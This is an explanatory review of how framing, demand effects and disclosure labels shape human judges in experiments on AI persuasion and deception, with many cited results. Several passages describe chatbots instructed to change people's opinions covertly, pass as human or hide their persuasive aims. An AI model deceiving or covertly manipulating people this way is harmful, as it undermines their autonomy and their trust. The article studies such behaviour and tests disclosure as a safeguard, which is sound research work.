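# How experimenter framing affects human judges in tests of AI persuasion and deception

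## How people are used to test AI persuasion and deception

Tests of AI persuasion and deception measure whether an AI system can change what people think or do, mislead them, or pass for human. Companies, government institutes and academics run them, mostly on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The evidence of persuasion is a change in a person, so researchers recruit people, usually online and for a small payment, to read the AI's messages or talk with it. Tests of mathematics or coding can do without these participants, because a computer can mark an LLM's answers or run its code.

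Participants in these tests form an idea of what they have signed up for. A study's *frame* is everything researchers tell participants about the study or lead them to believe about it, from the recruitment advert to the wording of the last question. Two studies can test the same model on similar people and get different results because their frames differ. Some changes of frame have affected results, but others that researchers had good reason to expect would matter have made no detectable difference.

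### Targets, raters and detectors

A human judge in these tests does one of three jobs. One is the *target*, whom the AI tries to influence. For instance, Goldstein and colleagues had people read propaganda articles written by GPT-3, an early LLM, and then asked whether they agreed with the article's thesis. About 43.5% agreed, compared with 24.4% of people who had read no article, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024).

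A *rater* scores the AI's messages. Karinshak and colleagues showed people pro-vaccination messages from GPT-3 and from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and people rated GPT-3's messages as more persuasive and their arguments as stronger. A *detector* decides whether the AI is lying or whether it is a machine. Spitale and colleagues showed people social media posts and asked whether each one was true and whether a human or an AI had written it. Noels and colleagues report that these participants could not reliably identify the AI's posts. The participants were better at spotting falsehoods, though they missed GPT's falsehoods slightly more often than human ones.

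Targets report opinions that the AI may have changed, raters give opinions about a text, and detectors give answers that are right or wrong. These roles also need different framing. Detectors have to know that some of the material may be false or machine-made, because finding it is their task. Giving targets the same information greatly changes the conditions of the test. Bai and colleagues did not tell readers who had written the political messages in their study, which were generated by GPT, and about 94% of the readers thought a human had written them. Asking those readers to look for AI text would have made it a different experiment. People's failure to detect AI text therefore does not show that it persuades them, and text that persuades unsuspecting readers might do badly with suspicious ones.

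### Do ratings of persuasiveness predict persuasion?

Raters are cheaper than targets because one rater can score dozens of messages in a sitting, while a target comes fresh to a given issue only once. Many studies therefore use ratings as a substitute for measuring persuasion directly. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 estimates of how LLMs compare with human persuaders. Two of the estimates are based on ratings of the messages, and the other ten on attitudes, intentions or compliance. Hölbling et al. caution that ratings may overstate persuasion, since people may give the answer that looks good, or one that has no consequences for them because the situation is hypothetical.

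The usual defence of ratings is that they correlate with people's attitudes. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis from 2007, combined 40 estimates and found a respectable correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude on its subject, after correcting for imprecise measurement. People who rate a message highly therefore tend to agree with its conclusion, but this could happen simply because they agreed beforehand. The correlation is little evidence that messages with higher average ratings also change more minds, which is what a researcher needs to know when choosing between messages or AI systems.

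People's ratings of messages can correlate strongly with their attitudes afterwards and still fail to identify the more persuasive message. Suppose three people read message A and rate it 40, 60 and 80, and their attitudes afterwards are 35, 55 and 75. Three others read message B and rate it 35, 55 and 75, and their attitudes afterwards are 40, 60 and 80. Across the six people, ratings and attitudes correlate at 0.95. Yet A has the higher average rating (60 against 55) and B has the higher average attitude (60 against 55), so anyone choosing by ratings would pick the less effective message. In real comparisons of 151 pairs of messages, ratings identified the more effective one 58% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

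During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, raters in the pretests for *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* judged several short messages significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on targets. All four raised the targets' intention to follow public health guidance compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently beat a standard public health message.

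In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. Their forecasts correlated with the real effects, although every group expected larger effects than the messages produced. Forecasting effects is slightly different from rating messages, but the result suggests that people's judgements of messages carry some information. It is reasonable to use raters to discard weak drafts, but a claim that an AI system persuades people should rest on measured effects on the people it tries to persuade.

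Even a target's stated attitude may not predict what the target will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour such as signing a petition. In its second study, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour.

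### A standard test, step by step

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments that are typical of tests in which people are the targets. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The researchers recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant wrote a few sentences to show that they could give a coherent answer, and read a consent form which explained that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. They then saw one randomly chosen political proposal, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result. Participants answered three questions about the proposal on a scale from 0 to 100: whether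 they opposed or supported it, whether it would be a bad idea (the researchers reversed this one when scoring), and whether it would have good consequences. They also explained their view in a text box.

Participants were then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, the AI was instructed to persuade the participant to adopt a particular stance without revealing that goal. Most of the control group also chatted with an AI, but about dogs, cats, phones or office work; the others read a non-political text. Conversations could last from two to ten turns, and the persuasive ones averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

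The *pre-post shift* is the change between a participant's first and second answers. Some of it may not be due to the AI, because people's answers can also change when they see a question twice or have thought about the issue in between. Researchers use a control group to measure how far answers move without any persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore subtracted the control group's average final answer from the treated group's, adjusting for first answers to make the estimate more precise.

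The experiments covered 19 models, 707 issues and 76,977 participations. On average, a persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points out of 100. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved it by an estimated 15.9 points. Part of the effect remained a month later.

Researchers still use variations of this design. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers completed a similar three-question scale before and after each of five paragraphs, one of them an off-topic control. Collecting five comparisons from each reader saves money, but it also gives readers more chances to notice the repeated before-and-after questions.

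### Where the frame comes in

A participant in a test like this meets the frame at seven points or so, beginning before the study opens.

- The *advert* gives the study a title and a description. "Debate politics with an AI" and "Share your views on current affairs" will attract somewhat different people, who arrive expecting different things.
- The *consent form* may mention AI, as it did in the *Science* experiments, or persuasion, or neither.
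- A *cover story* is a false or partial account of the study's purpose, which stands until the debriefing at the end.
- *Task instructions* tell participants whether to chat, to evaluate or to look for lies. The AI's own instructions belong here too, because they determine what it reveals. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, the researchers told the model to try to pass as human and not to let on that it had tailored its message to the reader.
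- *Labels* state who or what wrote a message. They can matter less than one would guess: the messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between labels.
- *Question wording* sets out what is at stake. The net-zero proposal above names its costs, and support would probably start higher without them.
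- *Payment rules* tell participants what they have to do for their money. In the *Science* experiments people earned a fixed fee and could stop after two turns, so nobody had a financial reason to agree with the AI. A bonus for correct answers would give people a reason to treat the AI as a source of tips.

### When a frame contaminates a result

It would be a mistake to conclude that every one of these choices spoils the measurement. What matters is whether the frame affects the two groups differently. Write the effect under a frame *f* as

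*E(f) = T(f) − C(f)*

where *T(f)* is the average final answer in the treated group and *C(f)* is the average final answer in the control group, both measured under *f*. A frame *contaminates* the result when it pushes the answers of one group up or down by more than it pushes the other's, for reasons other than the AI's influence on what people think. The size of the contamination is the difference between the two pushes.

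If the control group's true average is 50 and the AI has moved the treated group's true average to 58, the true effect is 8 points.

| What the frame adds to the answers | Treated mean | Control mean | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| 4 points in both groups | 62 | 54 | 8 |
| 4 points in the treated group only | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| 4 points in the control group only | 58 | 54 | 4 |

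A frame that makes everybody 4 points more agreeable cancels out. The same 4 points in the persuaded group alone turn an effect of 8 into a measured 12, an exaggeration of half. (The cancelling needs room on the scale. Someone already at 98 cannot go up by 4, which is one reason to choose issues with moderate support, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their first set of conversations.)

Cues in an experiment could push one group's answers more than the other's. Someone who hears the case for net zero for nine minutes and then sees the net-zero questions again can guess which way the researchers expect the answers to move, unlike someone who talked about dogs. The control conversation accounts for the passage of time, the repeated questions and the novelty of chatting with an AI, but not for this hint about the expected direction.

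Experience of earlier studies could have a similar effect. The 76,977 participations in the *Science* experiments came from 42,357 people, so more than 34,000 involved someone who had taken part before. The debriefing told participants that the researchers were measuring whether LLMs could persuade people. Random assignment spread returning participants across both groups, so general familiarity with the task should affect both equally. Knowing the purpose might still affect the groups differently if it made people resist persuasion, or go along with it, only when they recognised a persuader.

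Experimenter framing distorts results less when a study compares how well two AI systems persuade. If the framing adds 4 points to the measured effect of any persuader, systems with true effects of 8 and 6 points will measure 12 and 10, but the difference between them will still be correct. This holds only if the framing adds the same amount for both systems, which it might not if one system's goal is more obvious.

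### A right answer about the wrong situation

A frame can also change how much the AI actually persuades people, so even a study free of contamination can mislead. For example, people who are told that they are talking to a lobbyist's chatbot may become harder to convince. The smaller effect measured in that study would be correct for people who have had the warning, but it would be a mistake to apply it to people who have not. Psychologists would call this a problem of external validity, whereas contamination is a problem of internal validity.

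Hackenburg and colleagues raise a problem of this second kind about their own work. Long conversations full of information persuaded best, but it is unclear how many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversation with the same model added another 2.9. If, for illustration, a quarter of the people a campaign approached held such a conversation and the rest ignored the campaign, an accurately measured effect of 9.4 points among those who talked would average about 2.4 points across everyone approached.

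The two problems also need different remedies. To reduce contamination, researchers can hide the direction of the hypothesis or make the control group's experience more like the treated group's. Neither step helps if the whole study takes place in a situation that people rarely meet. Researchers then have to change the situation, most drastically by testing people who do not know they are in a study. A larger sample solves neither problem. With 77,000 participations the margin of error is small, but the framing still affects what the study measures.

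## When participants respond to what they think the study wants

*Demand characteristics* are cues that participants use to infer what a study is testing, and that may change how they respond. The term comes from Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that people try to work out what an experiment is for instead of simply reacting to what the experimenter puts in front of them, and that most of them want it to succeed.

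Orne's team wanted a task so dull that volunteers would refuse to do it, so that they could test whether hypnosis makes people more obedient. They gave each volunteer some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, took away the volunteer's watch and said that someone would return eventually. After five and a half hours the volunteers were still working, and the experimenter gave up. The team then had volunteers tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and people still continued for hours. When asked afterwards, they tended to say that it must have been a test of endurance or something similar. Each group had only three or four people, so this is more an anecdote than a finding, but it convinced Orne that volunteers assume an experiment has a worthwhile purpose and do their best to serve it.

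Someone who wants to be a "good subject", in Orne's phrase, needs to know what the experimenter hopes to find. Campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the laboratory and the procedure can all reveal this. In one of Orne's examples, researchers give the same test twice with some treatment in between, and "even the dullest college student" knows that they expect a change. The standard test of AI persuasion has a very similar design.

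### From a cue to a changed answer

A cue about the hypothesis changes a result only if the participant notices it, guesses the hypothesis, wants to help or hinder the study, and can do so with the available answers. In the standard persuasion test, the repeated questions and the AI's arguments make the hypothesis easy to guess, and participants can easily move a slider from 50 to 60. It is uncertain whether they care enough about helping to do so.

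Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, sort these possibilities by awareness, motivation and strategy. Participants may guess the hypothesis correctly, guess it wrongly, or form no idea of it. Those who guess may want to comply with the hypothesis or react against it. A helpful participant who guesses wrongly therefore works against the researchers, and a hostile one who has the hypothesis backwards unintentionally supports them.

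Strategy is how a participant produces the response. Participants can fake it, for example by answering 60 while still thinking 50. They can also deliberately imagine themselves into a state of mind and feel some of it, as people do when absorbed in a film. Corneille and Lush add a third possibility, *phenomenological control*, in which people produce the experience they think the situation calls for without realising that they are doing so. In a 1966 experiment they describe, participants had to say whether samples of distilled water contained salt. None of the samples did, but in follow-up interviews about 30% of participants said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

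Demand can therefore change what people experience as well as what they report. If someone's support for net zero really rises because they expected a persuasive AI to raise it, their second answer is sincere, and no check on honesty will detect a problem. But the expectation created by the study caused the change, and the same arguments on a campaign website might not move that person. It is hard to say how often this happens with political opinions, because most of Corneille and Lush's examples concern sensations, such as tastes and tingles, which are rather different from an opinion about carbon emissions.

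Stronger cues about a study's purpose may not have stronger effects. Orne suspected that the most powerful cues convey the purpose "effectively but not obviously". People who become fully aware of what the experimenter wants may shift their responses the other way, because they also feel a duty to be honest.

### What happens when researchers reveal the hypothesis

The most direct way to measure demand effects is to tell some randomly chosen participants what the researchers expect, and compare their responses with those of participants who were told nothing or the opposite. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies that manipulated such cues. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). If the standard deviation, which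 measures how much people's answers vary, were 25 points on a 100-point opinion scale, this shift would be about 5 points.

That average is a poor guide to any single study because the effects vary widely. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would be expected to fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter are below zero, which means the cue pushed people away from the hypothesis. A researcher who knows only that a study contains demand cues cannot tell whether they inflated the result, shrank it or had no effect.

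Political scientists have found much less. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known designs with more than 12,000 participants. One design tested whether people prefer news outlets friendly to their own party by having them choose between items labeled Fox News, MSNBC or USA Today. The researchers told some participants nothing about the study's purpose, gave others a hint, and showed others the full hypothesis. In another version, they gave some participants the opposite prediction, that people would prefer outlets critical of their party because they like to be open-minded.

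With *E(f)* again standing for the effect measured under frame *f*, Mummolo and Peterson estimated

*E(told the hypothesis) − E(not told)*

A demand effect favoring the hypothesis would make this difference positive, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero almost everywhere. The one borderline exception was negative, with people confirming the hypothesis slightly less when they knew it, and it did not recur when the researchers repeated the news experiment.

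The researchers then offered some participants an extra 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the offer shifted results toward the hypothesis in some designs. In one, which asked whether the US should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons, the effect of describing that country as a democracy grew by 14 percentage points. In a design about welfare, the effect grew by 5 points, which was borderline significant. Among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, even the money made no detectable difference.

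*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with participants from Prolific, the website Hackenburg and colleagues also used. The 2,254 participants played a dictator game (in which one person decides how much money to share with another), judged a moral dilemma, or went through an intervention meant to change their attitudes to a group. Telling participants the hypothesis did change what they believed the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed what they did, judged or felt in any of the three experiments. The attitude intervention is the closest of the three to a test of AI persuasion, because both involve trying to change people's minds.

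*When Reported Intentions Don't Match Behavior* (Ji, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. In the experiment, 531 people received messages about the risk of prediabetes, with or without a persuasive statement. Some learned that the study was about persuasion, some received a false explanation of its purpose, and some received no explanation. Disclosing the true purpose raised people's stated intention to look for information about prediabetes but did not increase how much they actually looked.

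People's sense that they knew the hypothesis statistically accounted for the whole rise in intention. Intentions also predicted decisions less well among people who felt more aware of the hypothesis. Ji measured this awareness after the experiment, so people may have partly inferred it from the answers they had just given. The difference between intention and behaviour does not depend on that measure, though, because Ji assigned the disclosures deliberately. Tests of AI persuasion usually collect stated attitudes, which people can adjust as easily as stated intentions.

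### How to put limits on a demand effect

Researchers rarely know what participants have guessed about a study's purpose, or how they would have answered had they guessed nothing. The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) show in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* how to bound the resulting bias without knowing either. They deliberately hint to participants that they want higher or lower answers, then measure how much the answers change.

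Suppose researchers want to know how far an AI moves opinion. They split the treated group in two and tell one half that they expect a large shift and the other half that they expect a small one. They do the same in the control group. If these cues are stronger than any hints already in the study, the answer people in each group would give if they weren't responding to the researchers' expectations lies between the answers of its two halves.

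| | Average shift when told to expect less | Average shift when told to expect more |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 11 | 14 |
| Control group | 1 | 3 |

With made-up figures like these, the treated group's true shift is somewhere between 11 and 14 points and the control group's is between 1 and 3. The smallest possible effect combines the lowest treated value with the highest control value, and the largest does the reverse. Writing *T* and *C* for the two groups and marking the cue with a minus or a plus,

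*T⁻ − C⁺ ≤ true effect ≤ T⁺ − C⁻*

so the effect lies between 11 − 3 = 8 and 14 − 1 = 13 points. The AI has persuaded people even on the least favourable reading. (These limits leave out sampling error, which widens them. De Quidt et al. give a method for including it.)

Comparing the two groups under the same cue shows only how they differ under that cue, which here is 11 − 1 = 10 or 14 − 3 = 11. Both figures could be wrong if the study's own hints push the treated group up and the control group down, a possibility the wider limits allow for.

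The method works only if people move, on average, in the direction of the cue. To check this, de Quidt and colleagues had people play a game twice, the second time with a strong request to give or invest more, or less, than they normally would. About 65% moved as requested, 30% did not move and 5% did the opposite. The deliberate cue must also be at least as strong as the hidden ones. Researchers can't check this directly because they never observe the answer people would give without any cues. If Orne was right that people follow subtle hints and resist blatant ones, the limits could be too narrow.

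The economists ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks. In the weak cue, participants read that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, of something than they normally would. The average gap between the "more" and "less" groups was 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the gap was not significantly different from zero. The strong cue began "You will do us a favor if" and produced an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations.

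In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either for no extra money or for one cent per 100 points. With the weak cues, the effect of paying them was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With the strong cues, it was between 0.23 and 1.21, a wide range but entirely above zero. So even if participants were under heavy pressure to please, money made them work harder, but how much harder is uncertain.

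### Why do the results differ?

Much of this evidence makes sense if participants often know the hypothesis but less often want to act on it. In de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, the weak and strong cues changed beliefs about the hypothesis by similar amounts, but behaviour moved more than four times as far with the strong cue, in which the researchers asked for a favour. Participants on Prolific also learned the hypothesis but did not act on it, while those on MTurk acted on it when Mummolo and Peterson paid them. However, de Quidt et al. asked about beliefs as a choice between two options, so the strong cue might have made people more certain without changing their answers.

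Many participants also miss the cue. In Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, 33% of participants who received no information picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Telling participants the hypothesis raised that figure by only 14 percentage points in one MTurk experiment and 19 in another, so many could not identify something they had read a few minutes earlier. The Qualtrics participants seemed to pay even less attention, which may be why the bonus had no effect on them.

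What the researchers measured also matters. De Quidt et al. mostly report how far a cue moves people's responses, whereas Mummolo and Peterson report how far it changes the difference between two groups. A cue that moves both groups equally changes the first measure but not the second. Mummolo and Peterson's participants also mostly saw only one version of the material, so to inflate the result they would have had to work out what the other group was seeing and answer in a way that widened the gap.

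De Quidt and colleagues found that people responded to the cues about as much when their choices affected real payments as when the choices were hypothetical. This conflicts with the idea, suggested by Ji's results, that demand affects answers that require little of people but not behaviour that requires money or effort. The stakes in de Quidt and colleagues' study were only around a dollar, though, so the idea may still hold for larger sums or for actions that take some trouble.

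Sample size may explain some of the conflict. De Quidt and colleagues found a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in the dictator game with their weak cues, while Woodley and colleagues found no effect in the same game. De Quidt and colleagues compared people cued to give more with people cued to give less. Comparing people who hear a hypothesis with people who hear nothing might give about half that gap, or roughly 0.12. The three Prolific experiments averaged about 750 people each, and an experiment of that size with two equal groups would miss an effect of 0.12 more often than it detected it, so the null result is good evidence against large demand effects but weak evidence against small ones.

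All these experiments are limited to measuring the effect of adding a cue. If participants have already guessed the hypothesis and are trying to help confirm it, telling them the hypothesis changes little. To check for this, Mummolo and Peterson identified people who had guessed one experiment's hypothesis unaided and looked at how they behaved in the next. The treatment effect was 6 percentage points larger among these people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mummolo and Peterson calculated that if the difference were real and entirely due to participants trying to help, it would inflate the average effect from about 18 points to 21. When they subtracted 3 points from each of 40 effects from earlier survey experiments, only two lost statistical significance.

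Demand probably threatens small effects much more than large ones. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested how much an ill-intentioned researcher could distort results by pushing one group's responses up and the other's down as hard as possible. Using participants from a laboratory, Prolific and MTurk, they could not eliminate or reverse any of the four classic effects they tried, but they could produce false positives in the larger online samples when there was no true difference. Larger samples make such false positives more likely because a tiny push is then enough for statistical significance.

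### Could AI persuasion be mere compliance?

A sceptic can reasonably argue from this that people in a standard persuasion test may not be persuaded at all, and may simply report the shift in opinion they think the researchers want. Unlike Mummolo and Peterson's participants, they do not have to imagine another group to know which answer would please the researchers.

Compliance would have to be strong to explain the whole effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, which averaged 9.4 points. If the standard deviation of people's answers were 25 points, that would be 0.38 standard deviations. This is about three times the gap between responses to the weak "more" and "less" cues in de Quidt's experiments, but smaller than the gap for the strong cues. Ordinary hints are therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect, while something that felt like a personal request might. The comparison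 is rough, since de Quidt's figures come from economic games and key-pressing. The experiments closest to political opinions mostly found smaller effects or none, but they did not use the repeated questions that make the purpose of AI persuasion tests so easy to guess.

Compliance alone also can't explain why persuasion varied with which AI participants talked to and what it said. If participants were only responding to the study's apparent purpose, these differences should not have mattered much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points and one from August 2024 by 8.6, though participants had the same task in both cases. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. With a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers generated at least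 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9.

These differences are hard to explain if everyone complies to the same degree. They also roughly limit how large a uniform compliance effect could be. Even if politeness accounted for all 6 points of the small model's original effect, and people were just as polite to the newer GPT-4o, nearly 6 points of GPT-4o's 11.8-point effect would still need another explanation.

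The sceptic can reply that participants may comply more with some AIs than with others. An AI that makes 25 factual claims in a conversation makes its aim more obvious than one that rambles, and it gives participants who want to please the researchers a respectable reason to change their answers. This is possible, but if participants change their answers more when they hear more apparent evidence, then what the AI says is affecting those answers, which is at least part of what people ordinarily mean by persuasion. To tell whether the arguments changed opinions or only made it easier to please the researchers, a study would need to vary how obvious the AI's aim is while keeping its arguments the same.

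#### Does an effect that lasts a month have to be real?

When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Someone who changed an answer only to be polite has little reason to keep the new position for a month, so this is good evidence that politeness doesn't explain all of the change.

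An effect that lasts until a follow-up survey is weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks, because people may remember roughly what they said and repeat it. Suppose a participant raises their rating from 50 to 60 out of politeness. When the same researchers ask the same questions a month later, the participant remembers being mildly in favour and answers 56. The follow-up then shows a lasting effect of 6 points on someone who was never persuaded. Memory could preserve a false difference between the treated and control groups in this way, though it could not create one by itself.

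Mummolo and Peterson mention a study in which Druckman and Leeper asked their main question only in the last of a series of surveys, in case people felt pressure to keep their opinions stable. De Quidt and colleagues worried that people who played the same game twice would also try to be consistent, but these people responded to the cues about as much as others who played only once. This suggests that a previous answer doesn't constrain people much, at least in a game. The obvious improvement for AI persuasion studies would be to question some participants only a month after the conversation, so that they have no post-conversation answer to repeat.

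Persistence also does little to rule out the subtler kind of demand that Corneille and Lush describe, in which people's opinions really change because they expect them to. Such a change could last as long as any other, so the follow-up is mainly evidence against faking. The 58% to 64% of the change that faded isn't clear evidence of compliance wearing off either, since people also forget arguments that convinced them.

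#### What would settle it?

Measuring behaviour is one way to make compliance harder. In Ji's experiment the disclosure raised intentions but not information seeking, so an AI's effect on what people do would be harder to dismiss as compliance. But behaviour is not a simple check on attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. Demand in the attitude measure could explain this, but so could the fact that agreeing with a cause and acting on it depend on different things.

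The bounding method would be more direct, and cheap. De Quidt and colleagues found that researchers can get similar limits without recruiting new groups, by repeating a question at the end of a study with a cue added. In a persuasion study, researchers could ask the usual final questions, then tell each participant that they expect people who had the same conversation to give higher answers than they normally would, or lower ones, chosen at random, and ask again. If the resulting limits stayed well above zero, it would be very hard to argue that participants were merely complying.

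Such limits would probably matter most for the small differences that large AI experiments can now detect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that tailoring messages to the individual increased persuasion by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Most demand effects should cancel in this comparison, but an AI that refers to the participant's own stated reasons may make its purpose slightly more obvious or the participant slightly more inclined to be polite. A very small change in either would be enough to produce 0.43 points.

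## What judges are told about the speaker and its purpose

Participants form beliefs about the AI as well as about the researchers. Someone discussing net zero with a chatbot may believe that it is a machine, that a campaign has set it up to win them over, and that it knows more about energy policy than they do. These are beliefs about the speaker's identity, purpose and ability, and researchers can create any of them with a sentence or two before the conversation starts. A *source label*, such as "AI-generated", tells participants who or what the speaker is. An *intent disclosure* tells them that the speaker is trying to persuade them, and of what.

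Judges' beliefs about the speaker are different from their guesses about what the researchers want, which demand characteristics prompt. People also form beliefs about speakers outside studies, but they only guess what researchers want when they are in one. A single sentence can prompt both. Telling judges that "this chatbot will try to change your mind" describes the chatbot and also reveals what the experiment is about.

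### One chatbot, three descriptions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) separated information about the speaker's identity from information about its purpose in a single experiment. The researchers recruited 1,500 UK adults through Prolific in the last week of July 2026, just before an EU rule began requiring chatbot providers to tell people they are talking to an AI. Each participant chatted for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The policies, procedure and persuasion prompt came from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

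Every group used the same chatbot, and only the screen around the chat differed. The server that ran the chatbot never received participants' group assignments.

- The control group saw a plain chat window.
- The label group first saw a card, for at least ten seconds, with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat.
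- The intent group saw the same card with more on it. A highlighted box warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and added that it had orders not to admit this. The card also quoted the start of the chatbot's actual instructions.

| Group | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI |
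|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 | 98% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 99% |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 | 99% |

The similarity of the first two shifts does not by itself show that the label had no effect, because a noisy study can easily miss a real difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an *equivalence test*, which presumes a meaningful effect unless the data rule it out. Before collecting data, they chose the largest effect they would treat as negligible, 3.7 points in either direction, or about 0.15 standard deviations. They then tested the hypothesis that the label raised persuasion by at least 3.7 points and the hypothesis that it lowered persuasion by at least that much. Rejecting both leaves only effects smaller than 3.7 points in either direction.

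An effect passes the equivalence test if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the bounds. After adjustment for people's first answers, the label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so it passed easily (*p* = .002). These data are hard to reconcile with the label reducing the chatbot's influence by more than about a sixth.

People noticed the label, since 97.8% of the label group correctly recalled it at the end. But hardly anyone learned anything new from it. Even without the label, nearly everyone in the control group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of them remembered a label they had never seen.

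The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). Only 79.1% of the intent group correctly recalled it, so the effect on people who took it in may have been larger. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that effect by treating random assignment as a nudge towards remembering a disclosure. Assignment to the intent group raised the share of people who remembered one by 77.7 percentage points. If the disclosure affected only people who remembered it, the whole average drop (6.66 points in this analysis) came from that 77.7%, and their drop was 6.66 ÷ 0.777 = 8.57 points. That assumption is doubtful because people can react to a warning and then forget it, so 8.57 is probably too high.

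Saying that the disclosure halved persuasion is also slightly misleading. Every group talked to a persuasive chatbot, so no group showed how much answers would change without persuasion. If answering the questions twice accounted for 2 points in each group, real persuasion fell from 10.6 points to 4.3, a cut of 59%. The difference in points between the groups would be the same.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list several limits. They tested one model with one persuasion prompt, on issues they chose because Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots had changed people's opinions on them. The disclosure lowered persuasion by similar amounts on the more and less persuadable halves of the set, 7.6 and 6.2 points respectively. Participants had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas a voter who saw such a card could close the window. Disclosures might also become less effective with repetition. And the intent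 disclosure combined purpose, method and concealment, so the experiment can't show which part reduced persuasion.

### Does it matter whether people think the speaker is a machine?

Researchers can't learn much about the effect of believing that a speaker is human if every participant already knows whether the speaker is human. They need participants who are unsure or whom they can deceive.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* showed 1,601 Americans the same GPT-4o message about a policy, attributed to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. Without a label, 39% of readers thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. When there was a label, most readers believed it (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one).

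The AI label lowered persuasion by 1.04 points compared with the human label (95% confidence interval from a reduction of 2.89 to an increase of 0.80), and differed from no label by 0.11 points. The gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points when the researchers dropped readers who disbelieved the labels, but narrowly missed significance. Older readers reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. A penalty for AI authorship is therefore possible, but it would be small compared with the average effect of nearly 10 points.

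Conversation might be different, because people can argue back. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. The researchers told some that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. At the end, 45% of the "expert" group wrote about their partner as if it were human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

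Other experiments have found differences, but in opposite directions. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected an AI label to help because they thought people would feel less defensive with a machine. Participants debated their COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs with Claude Sonnet 4. Confidence in those beliefs fell by about 7 points among people who were told it was an AI, and by about 13 among people who were told it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training.

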